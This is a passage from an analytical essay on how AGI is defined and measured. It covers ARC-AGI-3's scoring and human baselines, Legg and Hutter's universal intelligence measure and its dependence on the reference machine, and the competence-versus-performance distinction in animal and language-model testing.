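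Extra efficiency on one level can only make up for inefficiency on another. In a game with six levels and a human baseline of 10 actions on each, a machine that earns the maximum on the first five levels can take 12 actions on the last and still score 100% under the written rules. Under the equation it can take 22, more than twice the human baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* is therefore not quite right that a machine scoring 100% has matched or beaten the human baseline on every level, though this was true under the original rules, which had no bonus.

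### The change of April 2026

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a machine could score at most 100% on each level. The Decoder reported that the designers left out the best player to avoid being misled by one exceptional run. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the maximum score for a level to 115%.

The foundation gave two reasons for the changes. First, on at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the shortest solution impossible, so comparing everyone with the second-best player partly measured luck. Second, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%, because the other levels couldn't make up for the bad one. Both changes seem reasonable, and they raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

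The forum user momom2 still called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for machines "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. momom2 complained that the formula severely penalizes performance below human level, hides performance above it, and gives humans 100% by definition.

The formula does give weak players very low scores. A machine that completes only the first of six levels in every game, taking three times as many actions as the baseline, would score 1/21 × 1/9, or about 0.5%, roughly what the best model got at launch. With equal weights for all levels and no squaring, it would score 1/6 × 1/3, or 5.6%. But this machine would be far behind people by any sensible measure, and "p-hacking" is too strong a term for a formula that the foundation published along with its reasons. Squaring prevents a machine from earning half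 marks when it takes twice as many actions as a person. The complaint that humans get 100% by definition is more serious, because it raises the question of how well people actually do.

### What "solvable by humans" means

ARC Prize tested games on members of the public several times a week at a centre in San Francisco. The technical report lists 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while the released study lists 458 participants. Each participant received roughly $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of those people independently completed every level.

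The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is true by construction, because the designers removed or revised any game that fewer than two people finished. The rule is also fairly lenient. If only one person in ten can finish a game, a panel of ten still has a 26% chance of including at least two who can.

ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Everyone who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 people finished bp35 and 2 of 12 finished sp80. Adding up the results for all the public games gives 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. Only six of the games were finished by more than half of the people who tried them.

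Some of those who failed came close, such as the four people who finished eight of bp35's nine levels. In ka59, by contrast, three of the ten players finished all seven levels and three did not finish even the first. Under the scoring used for machines, those ten could not have averaged more than 44%, however efficiently they played. From the foundation's graphs, momom2 estimated that the average person would score between 40% and 80% on the test. Alberto mistakenly wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that humans reliably score above 90%, an easy error to make after reading that the games are 100% solvable by humans.

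The completion rates may also underestimate what people can do. Players had one attempt and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes, and the median unsuccessful attempt lasted about six minutes. With $5 at stake for each game, it could make sense to abandon a hard game for an easier one. But the researchers excluded people who raced through the games without trying, and did not count anyone who took 30 actions or fewer.

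"Solvable by humans" therefore means that a small group of untrained people will probably include someone who can finish the game. This shows that the game requires no special training, but not that a typical person can finish it. A machine that finished every game would do something that probably few, if any, of the participants could do.

The new baseline has a similar limitation because it is the median among people who completed the level, so those who got stuck do not affect it. When an even number of people complete a level, the designers use the slower of the middle two. If only two people complete it, the baseline is the slower of them, and both may be unusually good at such games.

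### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%. Alberto thought that score was terrible by human standards and an astonishing improvement on every earlier model.

OpenAI thought the test software was partly to blame. The Decoder reported that the official set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from its visible replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older material once the record grew too long. No leading model had got past the first level of that game under the official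 set-up. ARC Prize replied that it used the same set-up for every company's official scores to keep the comparison fair.

By the time Astra appeared in September, ARC Prize was reporting results from two set-ups. In the Standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it can also use its developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard set-up and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With its reasoning setting turned off, it still scored 35.2% and 96.7% respectively, so preserving private reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

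ARC Prize defends the Standard set-up by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the people in San Francisco did not forget their thoughts after every move, and most of them would surely have done worse if they had. The Provider Adapter therefore seems fairer for comparing a machine with a person, as long as it uses only features the developer offers for any task. Software written specially for the games, however, can contain the programmer's own solutions. In one experiment with such software, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on bp35.

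The Provider Adapter runs were also the ones in which Astra beat the median person on 96% of levels, taking about half as many actions on average. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

People would have come out ahead if efficiency had been measured by cost instead of the number of actions. Astra's 99.9% score cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $342 per game, while human players cost about $13 per game before bonuses. Most of the human cost was payment for their time, and electricity equivalent to the energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game. Astra's higher cost does not mean that it learned slowly.

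Other companies soon caught up. By mid-November ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. In the Standard set-up, however, Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*), so neither ranking shows which model learns better in general.

### The residual gap

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it declined to call Astra an AGI for that reason. It also notes that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Aguilera Briones worries that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence.

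The series is meant to measure what the foundation calls the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. The designers look for a task that people can learn easily and machines cannot, build a test of it, and look for another task when machines succeed. Their technical report describes the gap as a moving target by definition. On this view, AGI arrives when nobody can find such a task any more.

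This is a good way to design tests, because once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer show which model is best or what they still cannot do. ARC-AGI-3 revealed a weakness in models that were already solving research problems in mathematics, and gave developers a reason to fix it.

The gap is harder to use as a definition of AGI. Designers choose each new test partly because current machines fail it, which partly explains the low initial scores. A machine could learn 99% of human skills faster than any person and still score close to zero on a test made from the remaining 1%. The comparison is also one-sided, because people lose no points for things that machines learn easily and people do not.

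ARC Prize's position is consistent, although critics could accuse it of the common habit of discounting whatever machines achieve. If an AGI can learn anything a person can, then a machine that fails a task people find easy is not an AGI, but passing one test doesn't show that a machine is one, because many other tests remain. A commenter on Alberto's article compared this to Karl Popper's view of science, in which observations can never prove a theory, though a single one can refute it.

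Passing still has to count for something. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is an AGI, that an AGI would certainly pass the test, and that a lesser machine would pass one time in four. After the model passes, the probability rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%

If lesser machines pass nine times in ten, perhaps because developers have trained them on thousands of similar games, the probability rises only to 22%. The value of Astra's result therefore depends on how its developers prepared it, which outsiders do not know, and not on whether the foundation has another test ready. ARC Prize seems to accept this, since it calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

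The foundation has not specified how long designers would have to search without finding a gap before it would accept that a machine was an AGI. Without such a rule, people can keep claiming that AGI has not arrived as long as somebody can think of another test.

The next test may also change what "human performance" means. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. Most people can learn a simple game, but far fewer have invented anything important. If the foundation keeps its old rule, at least two out of every ten or so members of the public tested in San Francisco will have to solve these tasks.

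## Definitions that leave humans out

Chollet's formula for intelligence does not mention people, but ARC Prize needed human players to turn it into a test. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already tried to define intelligence without reference to people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they took a number of experts' definitions of human intelligence and looked for features that could apply to any system. They settled on an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they expressed as an equation.

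### A score over every computable environment

An agent, in this framework, is anything that receives information and chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Chess can be an environment, with a reward for winning, and so can a job that pays wages. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

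Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, which ranges from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer can simulate and whose total reward stays within that range. The total, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the agent's score.

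There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its program. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests often reward the same habit. If a question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

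Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent earns rewards by pressing the left of two buttons. In the second, it earns them by pressing a different button from last time. The third is chess. Suppose also that the shortest programs for these environments are 2, 3 and 6 bits long, although a real program for chess would be far longer. The environments' weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64.

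| Imaginary agent | Left button | Alternating buttons | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.016 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Learner that remembers its last move | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.338 |

The chess program plays perfectly but earns almost no reward. The simple learner tracks how much reward each button has given, but it cannot discover the alternating pattern because it ignores its own last move. Legg and Hutter rank agents like these in the same order, and put the chess computer Deep Blue below even the crudest learner.

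Legg and Hutter write that "universal intelligence is in no way anthropocentric." They base the measure on computation, which seems to be the same whatever culture or species studies it. They also don't assume that people would score well. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human sense organs, and they suggest that some machine-learning algorithms might not be far behind humans by this measure.

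Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, mention a related test on which people did no better than Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns from experience how much reward each action brings in each situation. They suspect that the test's environments, which had simple random patterns, suited algorithms better than people. They may be right, but the result shows how hard it is to take a surprising score at face value. When people do badly on a test of universal intelligence, someone has to judge whether people are less intelligent than assumed or the test is a poor measure of intelligence.

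The formula defines intelligence but is not a test of it, because no general method can calculate K. AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter devised earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it.

### The language that measures complexity

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and so does every weight in the formula. Legg and Hutter call this language the reference machine. In a language designed for board games, one bit might be enough to specify chess, while the two button environments might take 4 and 5 bits. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, and the other two would have weights of 1/16 and 1/32. With no change to the agents, the chess program would go from the worst of the three to the best, scoring 0.5 against 0.069 for the simple learner and 0.084 for the learner with a memory.

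Mathematicians can partly answer this, because a programmer can always write a translator from one language to another. Changing the language therefore changes any complexity by at most the length of the translator. A thousand extra bits hardly matter to a program a billion bits long, but the weights are powers of two, so a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter knew that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machines were simple.

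Eight years later Hutter helped to show how bad the effect could be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which everything depends on the agent's first action. Say that it presses one of two buttons. The left button brings the maximum reward forever, and the right button brings nothing forever. We give this environment a weight of 0.999 and shrink all the original weights to a thousandth of what they were, so that

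new score = 0.999 × F + 0.001 × old score

where F is 1 if the agent presses left first and 0 if it presses right. An excellent agent with an old score of 0.9 that happens to press right now scores 0.0009. A poor agent with an old score of 0.1 that happens to press left scores 0.9991. No agent at all scores between 0.001 and 0.999, and nothing warns the agent which button to choose.

These weights satisfy the formal rules because every computable environment still has some weight. The same trick works against AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent. Once we know which button AIXI presses first under the original weights, we can choose new weights that make that button the bad one, and AIXI scores almost zero.

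Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable policy (any way of choosing actions that a program could carry out) can score as close as we like to the maximum under some choice of weights. Their proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no reward once the agent departs from it. In a simpler example, an environment with a weight of 0.999 gives the full reward as long as the agent does nothing. An agent that never does anything then scores at least 0.999 out of a possible 1, so the measure rates it as almost maximally intelligent.

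They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". That is a little strong, because an agent has a definite score once we choose a language. But the formula alone does not determine which of two agents is more intelligent.

### Looking for a natural language

It is hard to say what a natural language would be, although Leike and Hutter agree that one designed to favour bricks is unnatural. We could accept only languages with short translators to and from some ordinary language, but somebody would have to choose the ordinary language. A language can also be rigged even if its translators are short. In the two-button example, the original environments keep a thousandth of their weight. Making each of their programs ten bits longer, little more than one typed character, would have roughly the same effect.

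The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural programming language without choosing one by hand. As Leike and Hutter summarise the idea, a universal computer fed random bits will sometimes imitate another computer, and it is more likely to do so when the program it needs is short. If we treat these chances as the probabilities of moving from one computer to the next, the natural computers would be those where a long random walk spends the most time. But the proportions of time never settle down, because no stable distribution exists.

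Legg and Veness took a more practical approach. They chose a simple language, BF, which has eight commands, and added a ninth that produces random symbols. They generated thousands of random programs, used each as an environment, and averaged the rewards. Shorter programs turn up more often in such a sample, so the average already gives them more weight. In trials of 100,000 steps, the agents finished in the order the researchers expected, from one that acted at random up to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI. Changing the number of symbols, or swapping the order of rewards and observations, made little difference. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learned slowly, while the other agents kept their order.

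This is some evidence that ordinary languages do not behave like the rigged ones. But Legg and Veness tested only BF and small variations on it, and most of their agents were versions of the same learning method. We do not know whether a very different language would rank a person, an octopus and a language model in the same order.

Human judgement also played a part in the experiment, since the researchers counted it as a success partly because the scores matched their expectations, which was hard to avoid. They also noted that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world. That seems sensible, but the real world includes coral reefs, stock exchanges and the inside of the sun, and physics does not determine which of these an intelligent agent should be able to cope with. If we choose the ones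 that matter to us, we are weighting environments by human interests.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares two agents by a vote among environments instead of using numerical weights. Each environment counts as a vote for whichever agent earns more reward in it. A single environment is not enough to compare intelligence, because another agent can match any agent's reward there by blindly repeating the same sequence of actions. If there are finitely many environments, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that the only reasonable way to combine the votes is to let one environment determine every result. If there are infinitely many, other rules exist, but nobody can write one down explicitly. Instead of choosing weights, somebody must choose which environments to include and which rule combines the votes.

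Still, choosing a standard for human reasons is different from using human performance as the standard. People chose the length of the marathon, but a runner's time does not depend on how fast anyone else runs. Similarly, people might choose a set of environments because they care about them, then find that humans do poorly in half of them. Such a definition does not guarantee that people count as intelligent, and its scale does not stop at the human level.

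### No free lunch

Some critics have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorems. David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known one in 1997. It concerns programs that search for the best value of an unknown function by testing one point after another. Any two search methods that never test the same point twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible function from one finite set to another, with each function counted equally. A similar theorem holds for learning. If every possible rule connecting questions to answers is equally likely, all learning methods have the same average accuracy on questions they have not seen.

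For example, suppose that an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the third. If all eight possible strings are equally likely, an agent that always repeats the second digit is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, which is half of them. An agent that always predicts the opposite is right for the other half. No strategy can do better or worse, because 0 and 1 are equally likely to follow any first two digits.

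Now suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six strings have 1/12 each. The agent that repeats the second digit is right with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3, and the agent that predicts the opposite is right with probability 1/3. The theorem no longer applies because the average is not uniform. Legg and Hutter likewise reply to their critics that their weights favour simple environments, so the standard no free lunch theorems do not affect them.

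They are right. A uniform average would also be a strange model of the world, because the past would be no guide to the future. Someone who had seen the sun rise every morning would have no reason to expect it tomorrow. The theorems do show that no agent can learn well without some assumption about which environments are likely, but that assumption can be about the world and does not have to come from human psychology.

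### What *The Relativity of AGI* proves

Majumdar defends the stronger conclusion that claims of AGI are undefined unless they specify a distribution of tasks, a measure of performance and a budget. Given these choices, an agent must satisfy nine axioms to count as an AGI. They include breadth (success on most tasks), transfer (experience with some tasks helps with others) and robustness (small changes to a task rarely ruin the result). Majumdar then derives several theorems, which vary a good deal in quality.

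According to one theorem, the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof puts all the probability on a task the agent does well, then moves it all to a task it does badly. The theorem follows almost immediately from defining AGI relative to a distribution.

Majumdar's proof does not support the further claim that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution can make an agent lose its status as an AGI. Such changes can disqualify only an agent that is already at the minimum success rate. If the minimum is 90% and an agent now succeeds on every task that comes up, it keeps its status unless more than 10% of the probability moves to tasks it cannot do.

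Another theorem states that an agent's average score under the least favourable distribution of tasks equals its score on its worst task, which is true because the distribution can consist entirely of that task. Majumdar infers that nothing can be an AGI independently of the distribution. But an agent that does well on every task in the family passes under all distributions, just as a calculator that adds every pair of two-digit numbers correctly gets full marks whichever sums we set. Perhaps no real machine could do this for a rich family of tasks, but the theorem does not rule it out.

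The argument against universal robustness contains a more obvious mistake. The robustness axiom allows some fraction of tasks, say 5%, to go badly after a change. The proof treats even a smaller fraction as a violation, so it works only if the allowed fraction is zero.

Majumdar's last main result is that no program can reliably certify which agents are AGIs, and no agent can reliably certify itself. The result rests on Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs a 7. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can tell which is which in every case. But Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If there are finitely many tasks and each has a time limit, a tester can in principle run an agent on all of them and check the results, though this may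 take impossibly long in practice. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

Majumdar's practical advice, to specify the distribution, does not need most of these theorems.

### Are humans general?

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his remarks and the reply from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun objected that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. He said that humans are terrible at chess, for example, because we cannot hold enough possible continuations in memory. Hassabis answered that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.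 He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but said that a brain can in theory learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data.

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people define generality in human terms and then present humans as the best example of it, and that people feel general because they do not notice what they cannot do. They say that Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other people, since an ordinary computer can beat him easily. Bats and dolphins find their way by echolocation, which most people cannot do well.

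Hassabis's appeal to theory does not prove enough to support his claim. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computer program by hand, including a chess engine that beats Carlsen. If the engine examines a million positions per move and the person takes a minute over each, one move will take almost two years without sleep. A cheap computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, but nobody calls it generally intelligent for that reason. Learning requires discovering the right program, which is much harder than carrying one out.

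Goldfeder and colleagues reply that under real limits of memory, time and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. This is true, but a poor reason to deny that people are general. There are 2^1024 ways of assigning yes or no to every string of ten binary digits, a number more than 300 digits long. Almost all of these assignments have no pattern, so describing one takes nearly as long as listing every answer. Failing to master them is hardly a gap in anyone's intelligence. The argument depends on counting patternless problems equally with the others, as the no free lunch theorems do.

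Their chess example is better because chess has plenty of structure and people are worse at it than machines. It shows gaps in human ability, but a system can be general without being good at everything. Hassabis is also right that it is remarkable for brains that evolved for hunting and gathering to invent chess and build 747s. Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare the breadth of human abilities with that of other known systems, because it is much greater than a chess engine's and much less than AIXI's.

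Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They propose measuring it by how quickly it learns. The second requirement improves on most human-referenced definitions because it gives credit for abilities people lack. But the first still uses human performance as the threshold and the range of human tasks as the minimum. "Useful" presumably means useful to people, though they deliberately leave utility undefined. Anyone measuring learning speed also has to decide which tasks the machine should learn.

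They expect specialized AI systems to outperform general ones. They say an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry will probably be worse at predicting protein structures than one that does only that. They argue that a system that spreads finite energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none for each. But effort spent on one task can help with another, as learning to read helps with both law and medicine. They acknowledge that training on several tasks sometimes helps and sometimes harms, so whether specialists do better is a question for experiment. GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics show that a broad system can be highly skilled, but not that a specialist of the same size would do worse.

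### Adapting with too little knowledge

The AI researcher Pei Wang defined intelligence in 1995 as an information-processing system's ability to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources", a formulation that Legg and Hutter quote. This definition requires neither human tasks nor every computable environment. A doctor in a busy emergency department rarely has all the test results or enough time to consider every diagnosis, but has to act anyway. A crow looking for food also has to act with limited knowledge and resources, as would a machine exploring another planet.

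Legg and Hutter object that the mention of limited resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limits, a definition does not need to mention them. If someone invented a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

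The rat is a good objection to defining intelligence as performance divided by resources, which Wang's definition does not require. Wang's definition describes the situation in which a system needs intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that an enormous table listing the best action for every possible situation would be highly intelligent if it performed well, and say that they do not care how it works. On Wang's definition the table is not intelligent at all, because it never adapts, and it is reasonable to think that whoever compiled it did the part that required intelligence.

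However, Wang's definition does not by itself provide a scale for comparing intelligence. A bacterium swimming towards sugar and a physicist with a puzzling result both adapt to their surroundings with very little knowledge. To say that one adapts more generally than the other, we need to compare them across a range of environments, which again raises the problem of how to choose those environments. The definition explains what intelligence might be without mentioning people, but it does not specify how much intelligence an AGI would need.

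Michael Timothy Bennett, who also understands intelligence as adaptation, sets the level of ability required for AGI by describing it as an artificial scientist. This standard is attractive because many of a scientist's claims can be tested by observation. If a machine predicts an eclipse, people can check whether the moon covers the sun at the predicted time, whatever they think of the machine's methods. A scientist also has to choose experiments with limited time and money, which fits Wang's account of what intelligence is for.

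But science is a human profession, and scientists differ enormously in what they achieve. Darwin did science, and so does a student who describes a new species of beetle. Requiring work on Darwin's level would exclude almost everyone, while a machine that only catalogued beetles would not be general. Bennett's proposal therefore still needs a threshold and a range of questions. People have to choose which questions they want a scientist to answer, even though the answers can be checked against nature.

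## When failure hides competence: animals and language models

Any definition of AGI has to be applied by testing machines, and a machine can fail a test of something it is able to do. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the capacity to do a task under ideal conditions, from performance, what someone actually does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky introduced these terms in 1965. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Firestone gives the example of a native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim".

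Babies drop their favourite toys, but this may be because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that unsupported things fall. Experimenters therefore showed babies puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the babies stared longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. That goes further than the longer stares justify, but the dropped toys were clearly poor evidence of ignorance.

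Clumsy hands are an auxiliary factor, something outside the tested competence that lowers performance. Millière and Rathkopf call the assumption that a language model must lack an ability if it fails a test of it "auxiliary oversight". They observe that researchers usually apply Chomsky's distinction to models in only one direction, often warning that a good score may come from memorised answers but seldom that a bad score may have nothing to do with the ability in question. Some linguists have also used the distinction to dismiss language models as irrelevant to theories of language. Millière considers this dismissal premature in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024).

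A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a failed test can be. Suppose an animal is equally likely to have an ability or to lack it. If it lacks the ability, it always fails the test. If it has the ability, it still fails with probability f because of auxiliary factors. After one failure, the probability that it has the ability is

f / (1 + f)

A failure lowers the probability from 50% to 9% on a well-designed test, where f is 0.1, but only to 44% on a clumsy one, where f is 0.8. Repeating the clumsy test adds little evidence if the same obstacle is there every time.

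### A gibbon's hands and an elephant's trunk

Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* retells a story from a book by the primatologist Frans de Waal. Experimenters gave gibbons a thin stick to pull in a banana from outside their enclosure. Chimpanzees and some monkeys did this quickly, but the gibbons failed and got a reputation for being backward. Then Benjamin Beck realised that a gibbon's hooklike hands, which are excellent for swinging through trees, make it hard to handle thin objects on a flat surface.

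In Beck's 1967 experiment, four hungry gibbons could reach through wire mesh to pull strings on a table outside. Beck had raised the ends of the strings so that the animals could grasp them. In the simplest problem, a string led straight to a piece of banana, and the gibbons took about nine seconds on average to get it. In the hardest, the string ran around a peg, and pulling the correct end at first moved the food further away. That took them 94 seconds on average. One gibbon never mastered a problem of medium difficulty, but all four solved the hardest one, and Beck thought they did at least as well as chimpanzees in earlier studies.

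Raising the strings showed that the earlier failures were poor evidence about gibbons' minds, but it did not show how much gibbons understand about strings. The gibbons pulled in strings with no food attached. They solved the hardest problem in 12 trials, but in 11 of those they pulled the wrong end first, and solving it once did not help them solve it immediately the next time. The earlier record also included at least one success, since two German researchers had reported in 1927 that a gibbon used a rake to get food.

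Elephants use tools to scratch themselves, yet they had done badly on problems like the ones chimpanzees solved in the 1910s by using sticks and boxes to reach bananas. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues gave bamboo sticks to three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and put fruit beyond the bars of their enclosure. The elephants used the sticks to hit the walls and pry at the doors, but never to reach for the fruit.

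The researchers then hung branches with fruit from a cable in the yard. They provided sticks again, along with something to stand on. Kandula, a seven-year-old male, got a plastic cube about 60 centimetres high, and the two adult females got a metal tub. In the first six sessions, each about 20 minutes long, Kandula did nothing useful with the cube. In the seventh, he got the fruit off a branch but could not pull down the branch itself. He walked away, came back a minute later, rolled the cube under the branch, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach the blossoms on a tree. Later he fetched it from a passage where the researchers had hidden it, and when they took it away he stood on a tractor tyre or a ball instead.

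Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were the problem because an elephant's trunk is its nose as well as its hand. To hold a stick, the elephant curls back the tip of its trunk, so it can't smell or feel the food it is reaching for. The cube left Kandula's trunk free and brought it closer to the fruit.

This explanation is plausible for Kandula, but it doesn't account for the females. Standing on the tub would have left their trunks free too, yet they never moved it in 28 sessions. One of them, Kandula's mother, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times in her adolescence, but even the improved test didn't reveal this earlier ability. Perhaps she no longer wanted fruit enough to move the tub.

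### The chimpanzee who beat the students

In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu had beaten people at a memory task. Five different numerals between 1 and 9 appeared on a touch screen, and white squares then covered them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. When the numerals were visible for about two-thirds of a second, university students and Ayumu both succeeded about 80% of the time, according to Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, the students' success rate fell to about 40%, while Ayumu's stayed close to 80%.

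Many people took this to mean that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. But Ayumu had practised for many sessions, while the nine people he competed against had not practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) found that two people became as accurate as Ayumu with practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who did even better, and complained in *Science* that the original claim had been "widely and uncritically repeated". The economist Jason Collins had repeated it in a 2012 blog post called "Chimps 1, Humans 0", which he corrected in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024).

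Matsuzawa has not conceded. He says that people in his own tests improved with practice, but none matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with all nine numerals. Ayumu's mother, Ai, was also experienced at the task but did only about as well as students trying it for the first time, so practice alone probably doesn't explain Ayumu's success. Read, Manrique and Walker reviewed the evidence on chimpanzees' working memory in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*. According to Collins, they put its capacity at about two items, similar to that of a four- or five-year-old child, and questioned whether Ayumu's task tests working memory at all.

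When the students lost, nobody concluded that humans cannot remember numerals. Other researchers looked for an auxiliary factor and found one within two years. They were right to look, and researchers should have done the same when gibbons and elephants failed their tests.

Practice is harder to treat as an auxiliary factor than the position of a string, though, because many hours of practice change the person, while raising the string only removed an obstacle for the gibbon. The trained players showed that people can acquire the skill, but not that the original nine already had it. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so by his definition the amount of practice is part of the result.

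### What gets in a machine's way

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. Zhou and Firestone took the second approach with programs that classify photographs. Some of these programs confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle. Such a program has to pick a label from a fixed list, which has no option for "a meaningless pattern". When people saw the same patterns and had to choose from the program's labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict, so the answer format explains some of the strange labels.

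Millière and Rathkopf identify three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models. The most familiar is an extra demand of the task. To test whether a model is sensitive to grammar, a researcher can give it the sentences "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask which is better. The researcher can also measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tried both methods and found that the probabilities often showed more grammatical ability than the answers did. Someone can speak grammatically without being good at answering questions about grammar, so the question adds a demand that has little to do with the ability the researchers wanted to measure.

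A model may also have too little computation available when it answers. Most language models do a limited amount of computation before producing each piece of text, and some problems need more. Letting the model write out intermediate steps often helps, much as pen and paper help a student who can't do a sum in their head. Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can process a question repeatedly without writing anything down. It had to complete a sentence about someone who was making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds of processing, but correctly favoured "glow sticks" after more rounds.

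The third kind is interference between two processes inside the model. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. A network could learn a method that worked for any pair of numbers and still do badly on new problems, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. Its scores improved when further training removed the memorised answers.

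### Three disputes about language models

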